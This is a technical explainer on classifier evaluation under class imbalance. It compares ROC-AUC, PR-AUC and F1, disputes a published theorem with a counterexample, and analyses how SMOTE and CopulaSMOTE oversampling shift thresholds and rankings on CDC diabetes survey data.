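In *Is the new model better?*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2020) use the same relation to compare two risk models over the whole curve. At each level of recall, they take the difference between the models' false positive rates. The difference in ROC-AUC is the plain average of these differences, while the difference in average precision is a weighted sum of them. Each weight equals the first four terms of the formula above, with the two models' precisions in place of the precisions before and after. Zhou and colleagues find that as positives become rarer, the weights grow for the highest-scoring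 positives and shrink for the lowest-scoring ones.

The effect on a whole area is just as lopsided. If five negatives move from the bottom of model A's list to the top, every positive slips five places, which adds 50 misordered pairs. ROC-AUC falls by 50/9,900, or 0.005, while PR-AUC falls by 0.353, from 0.633 to 0.280. The first five positives account for 0.323 of that loss, because their precisions drop from 1.00 to between 0.17 and 0.50.

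Fifty misordered pairs lower in the list have almost no effect on PR-AUC. If model A's lowest positive slips from rank 160 to rank 210, ROC-AUC again falls by 0.005, but PR-AUC falls by only 0.0015. An investigator who reads the list from the top would notice the five misplaced negatives at once and might never reach rank 160. Someone who must find every positive would have to check 50 more cases because of the slip to rank 210, but only five more because of the misplaced negatives.

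### What it is worth to correct one mistake

McDermott and colleagues describe the contrast in two theorems. Theorem 1 rewrites both areas as averages over the positives. Let *t* be the score of a positive, *F*(*t*) the false positive rate with the threshold at *t*, and *q*(*t*) the share of all cases that score above *t*, which McDermott and colleagues call the firing rate. Then:

ROC-AUC = 1 − the average of *F*(*t*)

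PR-AUC = 1 − (1 − *p*) × the average of *F*(*t*) / *q*(*t*)

Apart from the fixed factor 1 − *p*, the only difference is the division by the firing rate. A false alarm above a high-scoring positive counts for more because the classifier has flagged few cases at that point. For example, Model A's sixth positive is at rank 10, below four of the 990 negatives, so the false positive rate is 0.40%. The classifier has flagged 1% of the cases, including the positive itself. Dividing 0.40% by 1% and multiplying by 0.99 gives 0.40, which is 1 minus the precision of 0.60 in the table.

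McDermott and colleagues define a mistake as a negative ranked directly above a positive, and they correct it by swapping the two, which is the smallest possible improvement to a ranking. According to their Theorem 2, every such correction raises ROC-AUC by the same amount, but a correction higher up the list always raises PR-AUC by more than one lower down. They also use the theorem in an argument about subgroups with different prevalence.

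The half of the claim about ROC-AUC is certainly right. Each swap corrects one misordered pair and leaves the others unchanged, so in the example it always raises ROC-AUC by 1/9,900, or about 0.0001.

For PR-AUC, the gain is easy to work out exactly. Suppose a negative has rank *r* and the *k*-th positive is just below it, at rank *r* + 1. The swap raises that positive's precision from *k*/(*r* + 1) to *k*/*r* and leaves every other positive's precision as it was. After averaging over *n* positives, the gain is:

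*k* / (*n* *r* (*r* + 1))

In model A, the PR-AUC gain from correcting a mistake shrinks steadily down the list, as the theorem predicts. Swapping the cases at ranks 9 and 10 raises PR-AUC by 0.0067, while swapping those at ranks 159 and 160 raises it by 0.00004, about 170 times less. Model B has six mistakes to correct, and correcting the second raises PR-AUC more than correcting the first.

| Ranks of the swapped cases | Positive that moves up | Gain in ROC-AUC | Gain in PR-AUC |
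|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 1st | 0.0001 | 0.0033 |
| 11 and 12 | 6th | 0.0001 | 0.0045 |
| 19 and 20 | 7th | 0.0001 | 0.0018 |
| 29 and 30 | 8th | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |
| 49 and 50 | 9th | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| 89 and 90 | 10th | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Swapping the cases at ranks 11 and 12 gains more than swapping those at ranks 5 and 6, which contradicts Theorem 2. Model B meets all the theorem's conditions, which are a fixed dataset, distinct scores and mistakes between neighbouring cases.

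The error is in the last step of the proof. McDermott and colleagues correctly observe that a swap removes one false alarm at the positive's score. They then divide that false alarm by the firing rate and conclude that the gain must be larger where the firing rate is lower. But the swap also moves the positive up a place, which lowers the firing rate at its score. If the firing rate stayed fixed, the gain would be 1/(*n* (*r* + 1)), which always shrinks further down the list. The true gain is that amount multiplied by *k*/*r*, the positive's precision after the swap. For model B's first two mistakes, the proof's reasoning implies gains of 0.0167 and 0.0083. Multiplying these by the precisions, 1/5 and 6/11, gives the 0.0033 and 0.0045 in the table.

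The result also holds under the paper's formulas, which count only the cases that score strictly above a positive and leave out the positive itself. The gains are then 0 and 0.0045, which makes the exception even starker.

Correcting a ranking error thus raises average precision more near the top of the list, and also more where precision is already high. Su and colleagues reach the same conclusion by writing both areas as weighted sums over the positives. They find that ROC-AUC gives each rank a fixed weight, whereas in average precision a rank's weight depends on how many positives rank above it.

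In most rankings the two influences agree, because precision is highest near the top. They conflict in model B because its list opens with five negatives and then has five positives in a row. The formula for the gain implies that such an exception occurs only if the share of positives among the cases from just below the higher mistake to the end of the lower one is more than twice the precision at the higher mistake. In model B, that share is five out of six and the precision is one in six. Positives normally get rarer further down a list, so exceptions should be uncommon and occur mainly near the top, where a few cases can change the precision a lot. Theorem 2 therefore describes the general tendency but does not hold for every ranking.

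Such exceptions may be more common with oversampled classifiers. If synthetic points raise the scores of some unusual negatives above those of the clearest positives, the top of the ranking will look much like B's. Correcting the highest-ranked mistake may then raise PR-AUC less than correcting one slightly lower.

### When the two areas can disagree

ROC-AUC and PR-AUC are both computed by moving down the same ranked list, which limits how far they can diverge. Davis and Goadrich prove that, for a given dataset, the ROC curve and the precision-recall curve contain the same confusion matrices, except where recall is zero. They also prove that one classifier's curve dominates another's in ROC space, meaning it is at least as high everywhere, if and only if it dominates in precision-recall space.

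The proof compares the classifiers at equal recall, where both have found the same number of true positives. If one has a lower false positive rate, it has fewer false positives and therefore higher precision. The argument also works in reverse, from higher precision to a lower false positive rate.

One model dominates another if each of its positives, taken in rank order, ranks at least as high as the other model's corresponding positive. The dominant model then has no more misordered pairs and no lower precision at any positive, so neither its ROC-AUC nor its PR-AUC can be lower. The two metrics can favor different models only if each model has the higher-ranked positive at some point in this comparison, which means that the curves cross.

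The curves of models A and B cross at 70% recall, where both models have their seventh positive at rank 20. Model A is ahead up to that point and model B after it. Splitting the area under each curve there shows how ROC-AUC and PR-AUC favor different models given the same two rankings.

| Positives | Misordered pairs, A | Misordered pairs, B | Contribution to PR-AUC, A | Contribution to PR-AUC, B |
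|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 6th | 4 | 31 | 0.560 | 0.227 |
| 7th | 13 | 13 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 8th to 10th | 253 | 143 | 0.038 | 0.056 |

Model A has 27 fewer misordered pairs than model B on the first six positives, but B has 110 fewer on the last three, so B has the higher ROC-AUC. A has the higher PR-AUC because its lead of 0.333 on the first six positives outweighs B's lead of 0.018 on the last three.

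Davis and Goadrich constructed a more extreme case, again with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. One ranking places more than half of the positives very high and has an ROC-AUC of 0.813 and a PR-AUC of 0.514. The other has a higher ROC-AUC, 0.875, but a PR-AUC of 0.038. *Resolving power* (2023) notes that in such conflicts PR-AUC usually favours the classifier that performs better at low false positive rates.

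ROC-AUC and PR-AUC can disagree when the curves cross, but they don't always, and the size of a change in one area is a poor guide to the change in the other. Zhou and colleagues calculated the effect of adding a second marker to a risk model for an outcome with a prevalence of 1%. In two of their scenarios, the marker raised ROC-AUC by about 0.06. In one of these, the new curve dominated the old one and average precision rose by 0.33. In the other, the curves crossed because the marker improved the ranking of lower-risk people but worsened it among those at highest risk, and average precision fell by 0.072.

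They also compare two models that predicted acute ovarian failure in 875 women who had survived childhood cancer, 50 of whom developed it. One model used the radiation dose that doctors prescribed to the abdomen and pelvis, which is in ordinary medical records. The other used the dose that reached the ovaries, which specialists have to estimate at extra cost.

| | Prescribed dose | Ovarian dose |
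|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| PR-AUC | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Women with a predicted risk of at least 50% | 13 | 37 |
| Of these, women who developed the condition | 6 | 30 |

The expensive measurement slightly lowers ROC-AUC but greatly raises PR-AUC. The ovarian-dose model separated the groups better for about 90% of the positives. It did worse on the remaining tenth, about five women, and ranked them so low that they outweighed its advantage on the rest in the count of pairs. The last two rows of the table depend on a 50% threshold, so part of the difference there could come from one model giving higher probabilities overall. That can't explain the difference in PR-AUC, because rescaling the probabilities doesn't change it.

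With few positives, curves may also cross by chance. Su and colleagues re-analysed a breast-cancer screening trial in which more than 42,000 women had both film and digital mammograms and 335 turned out to have cancer. Digital mammography had the higher ROC-AUC, 0.753 against 0.735, and film had the higher average precision, 0.166 against 0.144. The standard error of each average precision was about 0.02, nearly as large as the difference between them. Su and colleagues couldn't measure the correlation between the two average precisions, which a proper test of the difference requires, because they didn't know which film and digital ratings belonged to the same woman. They estimated that the standard error of the difference would be 0.020 if the correlation were 0.5 and 0.009 if it were 0.9, so the observed difference of 0.022 could be noise or a real effect.

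If ROC-AUC and PR-AUC disagree about which of two classifiers is better, and the disagreement is not due to chance, neither classifier has the best possible ranking. Ma, Lyu and Zhang (2026) prove in *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* that ordering cases by their true probability of being positive maximises both metrics in the population. This ranking raises the fewest possible false alarms at every level of recall, so no other ranking's curve can rise above its curve. When two curves cross for reasons other than chance, each classifier has made ranking errors that the other has avoided. Model A's errors are in how it orders its hard-to-find positives, and model B's are the five negatives at the top of its list.

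## How F1 depends on the threshold

ROC-AUC and PR-AUC summarise a whole ranked list, but F1 describes a single cut through it. In terms of the confusion matrix, it is:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The denominator is the number of positives, TP + FN, plus the number of flagged cases, TP + FP. Models A and B are each evaluated on ten positives, so each model's F1 is twice its number of true positives, divided by the sum of ten and the number of cases it flags.

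| Cases flagged | Positives found by A | F1 of A | Positives found by B | F1 of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.46 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.55 | 6 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 7 | 0.47 | 7 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 7 | 0.35 | 8 | 0.40 |

Model A's ranking is the same in every row, so its ROC-AUC and PR-AUC stay fixed while its F1 varies between 0.35 and 0.67.

At the default threshold, B flags twelve cases, which happens to be the number that maximizes its F1. A flags three, but its F1 would be highest if it flagged five. B therefore has the higher F1 at the default threshold, but A has the higher F1 when each model uses its best threshold.

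### When flagging one more case raises F1

Suppose a classifier has flagged *m* cases and found TP of the *n* positives, so that F1 is 2TP/(*m* + *n*). It now flags one more case, which has a probability *q* of being positive. On average this adds *q* to the true positives and 1 to the flagged cases, and F1 becomes 2(TP + *q*)/(*m* + *n* + 1). A little algebra shows that the new value is higher exactly when:

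*q* > TP / (*m* + *n*) = F1 / 2

The same condition holds for a block of cases if *q* is the share of positives in the block. Model A has an F1 of 0.67 after five cases, so the next block raises F1 only if more than 33% of its cases are positive. Only one of the next five cases (20%) is positive, so F1 falls to 0.60.

If the scores are calibrated probabilities, each case's score is its *q*. Flagging the next case on the list raises F1 as long as its score is more than half the current F1. The scores fall while F1 rises, so the next score eventually drops to half the current F1. F1 peaks there because every later case scores too low to raise it. The best threshold on calibrated probabilities is therefore half the best attainable F1, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the best threshold is never above 0.5,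 and it reaches 0.5 only if the classifier is perfect.

The rule is circular, because one needs the best F1 to work out the threshold that achieves it. In practice, one tries many thresholds on labelled cases. If the scores are well calibrated, labels are unnecessary, because the scores of the flagged cases add up to the expected number of true positives. *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019) proposes a way to estimate the threshold from unlabelled data.

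The threshold that maximizes F1 depends on the best achievable F1, so it also depends on the other cases in the batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a case with a 10% probability of being positive. It should be flagged if it has the highest probability in its batch. But in a large batch where every other case has a probability of 50%, the best F1 is about 0.67 and the threshold is about 0.33, so the same case should not be flagged.

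The rule gives its strangest result when a classifier has learned nothing and assigns every case a score equal to the prevalence *p*. Flagging everything then yields an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*). Half of that is slightly below *p*, so every score exceeds the threshold and every case is flagged. Lipton and colleagues saw this when they tagged biomedical articles with terms from a vocabulary of 26,853 and chose thresholds to maximise the average F1 per term. Their model had almost no useful information about some very rare terms, and it attached several of them, including "Platypus" (threshold 0.02%), to more than a third of the test articles.

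### Why balancing can raise or lower F1 at the default threshold

For a classifier with some useful information, the best threshold is half the best F1 and lies between roughly the prevalence and 0.5. The default of 0.5 is at the top of this range. In the ideal case, balancing the classes is like moving the threshold to the prevalence, near the bottom. Whether F1 rises depends largely on which of these two thresholds is closer to the best one.

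The table shows an invented population with the same prevalence as before, 1,393 positives among 10,000 cases. The original scores are calibrated, and balancing multiplies all the odds by 6.18. Each row gives the F1 for a threshold that flags that row's group and all the groups above it.

| Original probability | After balancing | Cases | Positives | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 400 | 240 | 0.27 |
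| 33% | 75% | 1,600 | 528 | 0.45 |
| 18% | 58% | 1,500 | 270 | 0.42 |
| 5.5% | 26% | 6,500 | 355 | 0.24 |

The best F1 is 0.45, so the ideal threshold is about 0.22. Without balancing, the default threshold of 0.5 is far too high and flags only the first group, giving an F1 of 0.27. After balancing, 0.5 is equivalent to a threshold of 0.139 on the original scores, which is somewhat too low but much nearer the ideal. The classifier then flags the first three groups and F1 rises to 0.42, although the ranking of cases is unchanged. Lowering the threshold to 0.22 on the original scores would have given an F1 of 0.45.

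A strong classifier with very rare positives has the opposite problem. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* includes tests on 284,807 card payments, of which 492 (0.17%) were fraudulent. A random forest trained on the original data had an F1 of 0.86 at the default threshold. The thresholds that maximised F1 on separate validation data averaged 0.42, close to half that F1 (0.43), so the default was already close to the best threshold. Ideal class balancing would be like lowering the threshold to 0.17% and flagging every payment with more than about a 1 in 580 chance of fraud.

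As an invented example, suppose the forest finds 394 of the frauds and raises 29 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.86. If balancing led it to find 40 more frauds but also raise 1,400 more false alarms, its F1 would fall to 0.37, even though the extra false alarms would affect only about 0.5% of the honest payments.

This explanation is only a guide, because the change in F1 between two thresholds depends on how many cases lie between them as well as on how far apart they are. It also assumes calibrated scores and an unchanged ranking, and it can be wrong when either assumption fails. On the fraud data, for example, logistic regression reached an F1 of 0.77 with tuning, which implies a threshold of 0.38, but the tuned thresholds averaged 0.12, probably because the model's scores were too low for payments near the cut-off.

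If oversampling with SMOTE balanced the classes fully and multiplied all the odds by 578, the best threshold on the new scores should have been above 0.99 for every model. Gradient boosting and a neural network came close, with average tuned thresholds of 0.98 in a search that stopped at 0.99. But the random forest's average was only 0.73, which suggests that SMOTE raised the odds of its borderline payments by a factor closer to 4 than to 578.

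### Tuning the threshold on separate data

Threshold tuning keeps the trained classifier as it is and searches for a better cut-off. The procedure in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* guards against choosing the threshold on the cases used to judge it:

1. Set aside some cases for testing.
2. Split the rest into a training set and a smaller validation set.
3. Train the classifier on the training set, and apply any oversampling only there.
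4. Compute F1 on the validation set at every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99, and keep the threshold with the highest value.
5. Apply this threshold, unchanged, to the test cases.

The study repeats these steps with different test sets and averages the results. The search itself is cheap because it doesn't involve any retraining.

Choosing the threshold on the test cases inflates F1, because the highest of 99 values is partly luck. Model A's best F1 of 0.67 comes from looking at where the ten positives ended up, so it is an upper limit rather than an estimate of how A would do on new cases.

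Lipton and colleagues call the problem a winner's curse and show that F1 is especially prone to it. Suppose a classifier assigns random scores to 1,000 cases, ten of them positive. The best policy for future cases is to flag everything, which gives an F1 of 0.02. But if the highest-scoring case happens to be positive, flagging it alone gives an F1 of 0.18. Whenever at least one positive is among the 90 highest-scoring cases, which happens about 61% of the time, some higher threshold will have a better F1 on this sample than flagging everything.

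A separate validation set removes the bias from the test result, but the threshold may still be unreliable. *RUBRIC* (2026) points out that F1 changes in large jumps if the validation set has few positives, and that the best threshold can then land at either extreme of the score range. On the fraud data, each validation set had about 79 frauds, and the random forest's tuned thresholds had a standard deviation of 0.13. This variation did little harm, since test F1 was 0.859 with tuning and 0.861 without. F1 is often nearly flat around its peak, so a threshold that is somewhat off may lower it very little.

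*Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that any score that ranks cases by their true probabilities, even an uncalibrated one, can reach the best F1 with a suitable threshold. If the ranking is wrong, tuning can only find the best threshold for that ranking. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) illustrates this with an artificial dataset on which the best possible F1 is 67.5%. Tuning the threshold brought two support vector machines, a type of classifier, to that level. Logistic regression reached only 56.5%, because it could not represent the shape of the regions where positives were common.

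### What F1 leaves out

True negatives do not appear in the F1 formula. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) take a classifier with 90 true positives, 10 misses and 10 false alarms, and vary the number of true negatives from 0 to 10,000. F1 stays at 0.90. In *A Review of the F-Measure*, Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023) consider this reasonable for document search, where F1 originated, because a collection may contain any number of irrelevant documents. They argue that it is inappropriate for cancer detection, where it matters to healthy people whether the classifier clears them.

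F1's omission of true negatives matters less than it may seem on a single test set. The number of negatives is fixed, so the number of false alarms, which F1 does include, determines the number of true negatives. The main difficulty is how much weight F1 gives to false alarms.

Very different classifiers can also have the same F1. In an example from Christen and colleagues with 300 positives and 700 negatives, one classifier has a precision of 94% and a recall of 65%, and another has a precision of 65% and a recall of 93%. Both have an F1 of 0.77, but the first misses 105 positives and raises 12 false alarms, while the second misses 20 and raises 148. Christen and colleagues therefore advise against reporting F1 without precision and recall.

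Comparing F1 between populations is risky because F1 depends on prevalence. Baygin and colleagues calculate that a classifier with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% has an F1 of 0.84 when half the cases are positive and 0.016 when one in a thousand is. Flagging every case gives an F1 of 0.67 at a prevalence of 50% and 0.02 at 1%. An F1 of 0.5 is therefore worse than flagging everything at 50% prevalence, but 25 times as high at 1%.

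### How F1 weighs misses against false alarms

The half-of-F1 rule implies an exchange rate between the two kinds of error. For each extra true positive, a classifier can add up to 2/F1 − 1 false alarms without lowering its F1. That is 3.4 false alarms at an F1 of 0.45, but only 1.3 at 0.86. The rate depends on the classifier's current F1, not on the actual costs of missing a fraud or investigating an honest customer.

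Hand and Christen raised a closely related objection in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, which concerns software that matches records of the same person. They rewrite F1 as an ordinary weighted average:

F1 = *w* × recall + (1 − *w*) × precision, where *w* = positives / (positives + flagged cases)

The weight *w* changes with the number of flagged cases, so it may differ between two classifiers. At the default thresholds, recall has a weight of 77% for model A and 45% for model B. If both models had A's weights, B would score higher, 0.58 to 0.46. With B's weights, A would score higher, 0.68 to 0.55. Hand and Christen argue that the importance of recall should depend on the problem, not on the method under evaluation.

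They suggest choosing thresholds so that every method flags the same number of cases. If that number equals the number of positives, recall and precision get equal weight, and there are as many misses as false alarms. Models A and B would each flag ten cases, and A would score 0.60 to B's 0.50. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) tests a practical version of this rule, which sets the threshold on validation data so that the share of flagged cases matches the share of positives.

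The exchange rate above varies between classifiers whether or not F1 is rewritten as an arithmetic mean. One could reply that the changing weights come from the rewriting, since the original harmonic mean always gives precision and recall equal weight, but that answers the objection only as a matter of form.

The information scientist C. J. van Rijsbergen, whose work in the 1970s led to F1, gave a more substantial defence of the harmonic mean. He assumed that users become less willing to trade precision for recall as they give up more precision, and the harmonic mean fits this pattern. Christen and colleagues respond that other averages, including the geometric mean, also fit it, so the choice remains arbitrary.

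Critics have also complained that F1, unlike precision or recall, has no plain meaning. *F∗* (Hand, Christen and Kirielle, 2020) transforms it into a measure that has one, F1/(2 − F1), which equals TP/(TP + FP + FN). This is the share of cases that are both positive and flagged, out of all cases that are either. The new measure is easier to interpret, but it always ranks classifiers in the same order as F1, so it trades precision against recall in the same way.

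Sumpter (2023), in *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure*, partially defends the threshold that maximises F1. Recall times precision is the chance that a randomly chosen positive was flagged and that a randomly chosen flagged case is a true positive. Sumpter shows that maximising F1 comes close to maximising this chance, which makes the threshold a reasonable choice when nobody has specified the costs, but not necessarily when the costs are known.

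F-beta, a generalisation of F1, lets the user put more weight on recall:

F-beta = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP)

F1 is F-beta with β = 1. With β = 2, each miss counts four times as much as a false alarm in the denominator. By the same reasoning as before, the best threshold on calibrated probabilities is the best F-beta divided by 1 + β², so for F2 it is a fifth of the best F2. In the invented population of 10,000, F2 is 0.51 when the classifier flags the first two groups and 0.57 when it flags the first three. The default threshold after balancing, which was slightly too low for F1, is therefore right for F2.

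The exchange rate still depends on performance, however. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, shows that F-beta gives an advantage to whichever classifier flags more cases when two classifiers have the same weighted total of errors. For F1, the reason is that:

1 − F1 = (misses + false alarms) / (positives + flagged cases)

Ferrer's examples include three classifiers that each make 90 errors on a dataset of 100 positives and 900 negatives. F1 is 0.69 if all the errors are false alarms, 0.55 if half are misses, and 0.18 if all are misses. This ranking may suit someone who cares more about misses, but Ferrer recommends stating the cost of each type of error and calculating the expected cost instead. Net benefit, a metric common in medical research, also uses explicit costs.

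Baygin and colleagues show how far the threshold that maximises F1 can be from the one that minimises the weighted error total. In a simulated test set of 2,000 cases with a prevalence of 10%, they count each miss as 20 false alarms. The threshold that maximised F1 on validation data missed 44 of the 200 positives and produced 67 false alarms, for a weighted total of 947. A threshold chosen to reach 95% recall missed 10 positives and produced 348 false alarms, for a weighted total of 548. Of the five thresholds compared, the one chosen for F1 had the highest F1 on the test set, 0.74, and also the highest weighted total.

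## A diabetes survey where F1 rose and both areas fell

The CopulaSMOTE study by Aich and colleagues compares the F1 of several oversampling methods at the default threshold, so a difference between two methods may reflect a threshold shift, a ranking change or both. Its largest dataset comes from a 2015 telephone survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), in which 35,346 of 253,680 people (13.9%) reported having diabetes. The classifiers predicted who these people were from 21 other survey answers, such as those on weight, blood pressure and difficulty walking.

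One of the classifiers was XGBoost, a version of gradient boosting. When CopulaSMOTE replaced SMOTE, XGBoost's F1 rose from 0.285 to 0.436, but its ROC-AUC fell from 0.824 to 0.809 and its PR-AUC from 0.420 to 0.370. Aich and colleagues attribute all three changes to a shift towards higher recall. Such a shift can explain the rise in F1, but not the falls in ROC-AUC and PR-AUC.

### Synthetic people built from real answers

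Unlike SMOTE, which interpolates, CopulaSMOTE only reuses values that real positives have, in new combinations. It decides which values go together with a copula, a statistical model of how variables are related that ignores how each one is distributed on its own. The method has four steps:

1. Rank the real positives on each feature, and divide the ranks by the number of positives plus one, so that they lie between 0 and 1.
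2. Fit a copula to these ranks.
3. Draw new sets of ranks from the copula, one set for each synthetic person.
4. Replace each rank with the value that the real positive at that position has.

Suppose 75% of the people with diabetes have high blood pressure. Ranks up to 0.25 then become "no" and higher ranks become "yes", so no synthetic person can get an answer in between. Aich and colleagues describe the method as "dependence-guided recombination" of observed values.

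Yes-or-no answers cause trouble in the first step because thousands of people tie. The method breaks the ties by adding a tiny amount of random noise, which puts everyone who answered "yes" in an arbitrary order and hides part of the relationship between features. In an extreme, invented example, two yes-or-no features always agree, and each splits the positives in half. A Gaussian copula, one of the six kinds the method can choose for a pair of features, would make them disagree in about a quarter of the synthetic people. The method also simplifies the relationships among larger groups of features by keeping only the first three of the 20 layers in a full model of this survey. Aich and colleagues acknowledge that the result is approximate for this type of data.

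### Five classifiers, four rivals and ten tests

Aich and colleagues compared CopulaSMOTE with SMOTE, Borderline SMOTE, ADASYN and a normalizing flow (a neural network that learns to turn random noise into cases resembling the real positives). They trained five classifiers on data from each method: random forest, gradient boosting, XGBoost, logistic regression and a multilayer perceptron (a basic neural network). They left the classifiers at their default settings, except that they gave logistic regression more time to converge.

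They split the survey at random into two halves with equal prevalence, trained on one, tested on the other, and then swapped them. Five such splits gave ten results for each combination of method and classifier. Each training half had about 17,700 positives and 109,200 negatives, so CopulaSMOTE added about 91,500 synthetic positives to balance the classes, or 5.18 for each real one. The test halves contained only real people, at the original prevalence.

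Every split reuses the same people, so the ten results are not independent and an ordinary t-test would exaggerate the certainty. The study instead uses a test that Thomas Dietterich designed for this situation. It divides the difference between two methods in the first of the ten results by an estimate of how much such differences vary, which comes from comparing the two halves of each split. With five degrees of freedom, the resulting value must be above 2.57 or below −2.57 to be significant at the 5% level.

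On the CDC data, CopulaSMOTE was significantly better than a rival method in 25 of 60 comparisons and significantly worse in 12. Chance alone would produce about three significant results, so most of these differences are probably real. But they depend heavily on the metric. CopulaSMOTE won 16 of the 20 comparisons on F1 and lost none. On ROC-AUC it won six and lost five, and on PR-AUC it won three and lost seven.

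| Classifier | F1: SMOTE | F1: CopulaSMOTE | F1: flow | ROC-AUC: SMOTE | ROC-AUC: CopulaSMOTE | ROC-AUC: flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.343 | 0.426 | 0.249 | 0.798 | 0.799 | 0.799 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.438 | 0.445 | 0.272 | 0.822 | 0.825 | 0.828 |
| XGBoost | 0.285 | 0.436 | 0.263 | 0.824 | 0.809 | 0.826 |
| Logistic regression | 0.443 | 0.446 | 0.425 | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.797 |
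| Neural network | 0.422 | 0.434 | 0.289 | 0.789 | 0.808 | 0.822 |

Of the five classifiers trained with SMOTE, XGBoost has the highest ROC-AUC but the lowest F1. Its F1 at the default threshold is 0.285, barely above the 0.245 that flagging everyone in the survey would give. Logistic regression has an F1 of 0.443, even though it ranks people slightly worse than XGBoost does. The most likely reason for XGBoost's low F1 is a badly placed threshold. If half of the people it flagged had diabetes, its F1 would imply a recall of only 20%.

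Random forest's F1 also rose sharply with CopulaSMOTE, by 0.083, while its ROC-AUC stayed the same. Hassanat and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that the threshold moved.

### Gradient boosting: 45 more cases and 152 more false alarms

Gradient boosting's F1 barely changed, from 0.438 with SMOTE to 0.445 with CopulaSMOTE, but its recall jumped from 0.446 to 0.767. F1 and recall together determine precision:

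precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1)

This gives a precision of about 0.43 with SMOTE and 0.31 with CopulaSMOTE. In a group of 1,000 people with the survey's prevalence, 139 have diabetes, and the results would be:

| Per 1,000 people | SMOTE | CopulaSMOTE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 144 | 341 | 196 |
| Cases found | 62 | 107 | 45 |
| False alarms | 82 | 234 | 152 |
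| Cases missed | 77 | 32 | −45 |

These counts are approximate because they are calculated from averages over the ten tests, and rounding explains why the first row seems to be off by one. The error should be small, because recall varied by less than one percentage point between tests. Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and the share of negatives left unflagged. The counts for CopulaSMOTE give a balanced accuracy of 0.748, and Aich and colleagues report 0.7476, the highest of all 25 combinations of method and classifier.

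Of the 196 additional people flagged, 45 (about 23%) have diabetes. Flagging more people raises F1 only if this share exceeds 22%, half the current F1. The share is just above that, so the two classifiers have nearly equal F1 scores, even though one flags more than twice as many people as the other. The better choice for a screening programme depends on how the harm of a missed case compares with the burden of a follow-up test.

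Very little of the difference comes from a better ranking. ROC-AUC is the average recall over all false positive rates, so CopulaSMOTE's advantage of 0.003 means that at the same false positive rate it finds, on average, an additional 0.3% of the people with diabetes, or less than half a person per 1,000 people. The advantage could be somewhat larger at the false positive rate a programme chooses, but it would have to be a hundred times the average to account for the 45 extra cases. Nearly all of them must come from where the threshold is set, and the model trained with SMOTE could have found most of them with a lower threshold and a similar number of false alarms.

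### Why XGBoost's two areas fell

With XGBoost, the ranking itself got worse. Flagging more people from the same ranking can't change ROC-AUC or PR-AUC. Aich and colleagues nonetheless write that the synthetic cases "shift the classifier toward higher minority-class recall", and that this raises F1 but lowers both areas by reducing precision at low recall.

In the same study, gradient boosting's recall rose by 32 percentage points and its ROC-AUC rose slightly. This result is a counterexample to the claim that a shift towards recall lowers the area.

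The test data can't explain the fall either, because both methods were tested on the same unaltered halves of the survey. The drop of 0.015 in ROC-AUC is about seven times the standard deviation between tests. XGBoost must have ranked people less well after training on CopulaSMOTE's synthetic cases. When one person with diabetes is paired with one without, the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 17.6% to 19.1%. At the same false positive rate, the classifier would find about two fewer people with diabetes per 1,000 people surveyed, averaged over all false positive rates.

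The published precision-recall curves indicate where the ranking got worse. At low recall, XGBoost's curve for CopulaSMOTE lies below the curves for all four alternatives. Low recall corresponds to the top of the ranked list, so with CopulaSMOTE more people without diabetes received some of the highest scores. The caption describes CopulaSMOTE as having higher recall, but every precision-recall curve covers all levels of recall, so that description can only apply to the results at the default threshold.

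The sizes of the two falls also indicate that most of the precision was lost near the top of the list. PR-AUC fell by 0.050, so precision dropped by an average of five percentage points over all levels of recall. ROC-AUC fell by 0.015, so the false positive rate rose by an average of 1.5 points. At 80% recall, a five-point drop in precision from 30% to 25% would take 74 more false alarms per 1,000 people and raise the false positive rate by nearly nine points, about six times the average rise. At 20% recall, a ten-point drop from 60% to 50% takes only nine more false alarms per 1,000 and raises the false positive rate by 1.1 points. That is still less than the average rise, so some people further down the list probably changed places as well.

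It is harder to say why the order got worse. The weakened relationships between yes-or-no answers may be one cause. If synthetic people have combinations of conditions that are unusual among real people with diabetes, a classifier that uses combinations may learn to give some healthy people very high scores. XGBoost's trees are deeper by default than those of ordinary gradient boosting, so they can pick up more complicated combinations. But depth can't be the whole explanation, because random forests usually grow even deeper trees and their ROC-AUC hardly changed.

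### Can the trees recognise SMOTE's fractions?

It is also puzzling that XGBoost flagged so few people after training on SMOTE's data, which should have raised everyone's scores. As with Liu's census data, the trees may have separated SMOTE's synthetic people from real ones by fractional values, such as 0.4, in features stored as 0 for no and 1 for yes.

A tree can isolate such fractional values with two splits, one just above 0 and one just below 1. All the training cases in between are synthetic positives, so the tree can give them a very high score. Training then tends to raise the scores of real people less, so few of them would pass 0.5. CopulaSMOTE's synthetic people have no fractional answers, so the classifier can only score them highly by also raising the scores of real people who resemble them.

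If this hypothesis is right, logistic regression should behave differently, because it gives each feature one weight and can't single out middle values. Its F1 was indeed almost the same with SMOTE and CopulaSMOTE, 0.443 and 0.446, while the gaps for random forest and XGBoost were 0.083 and 0.150.

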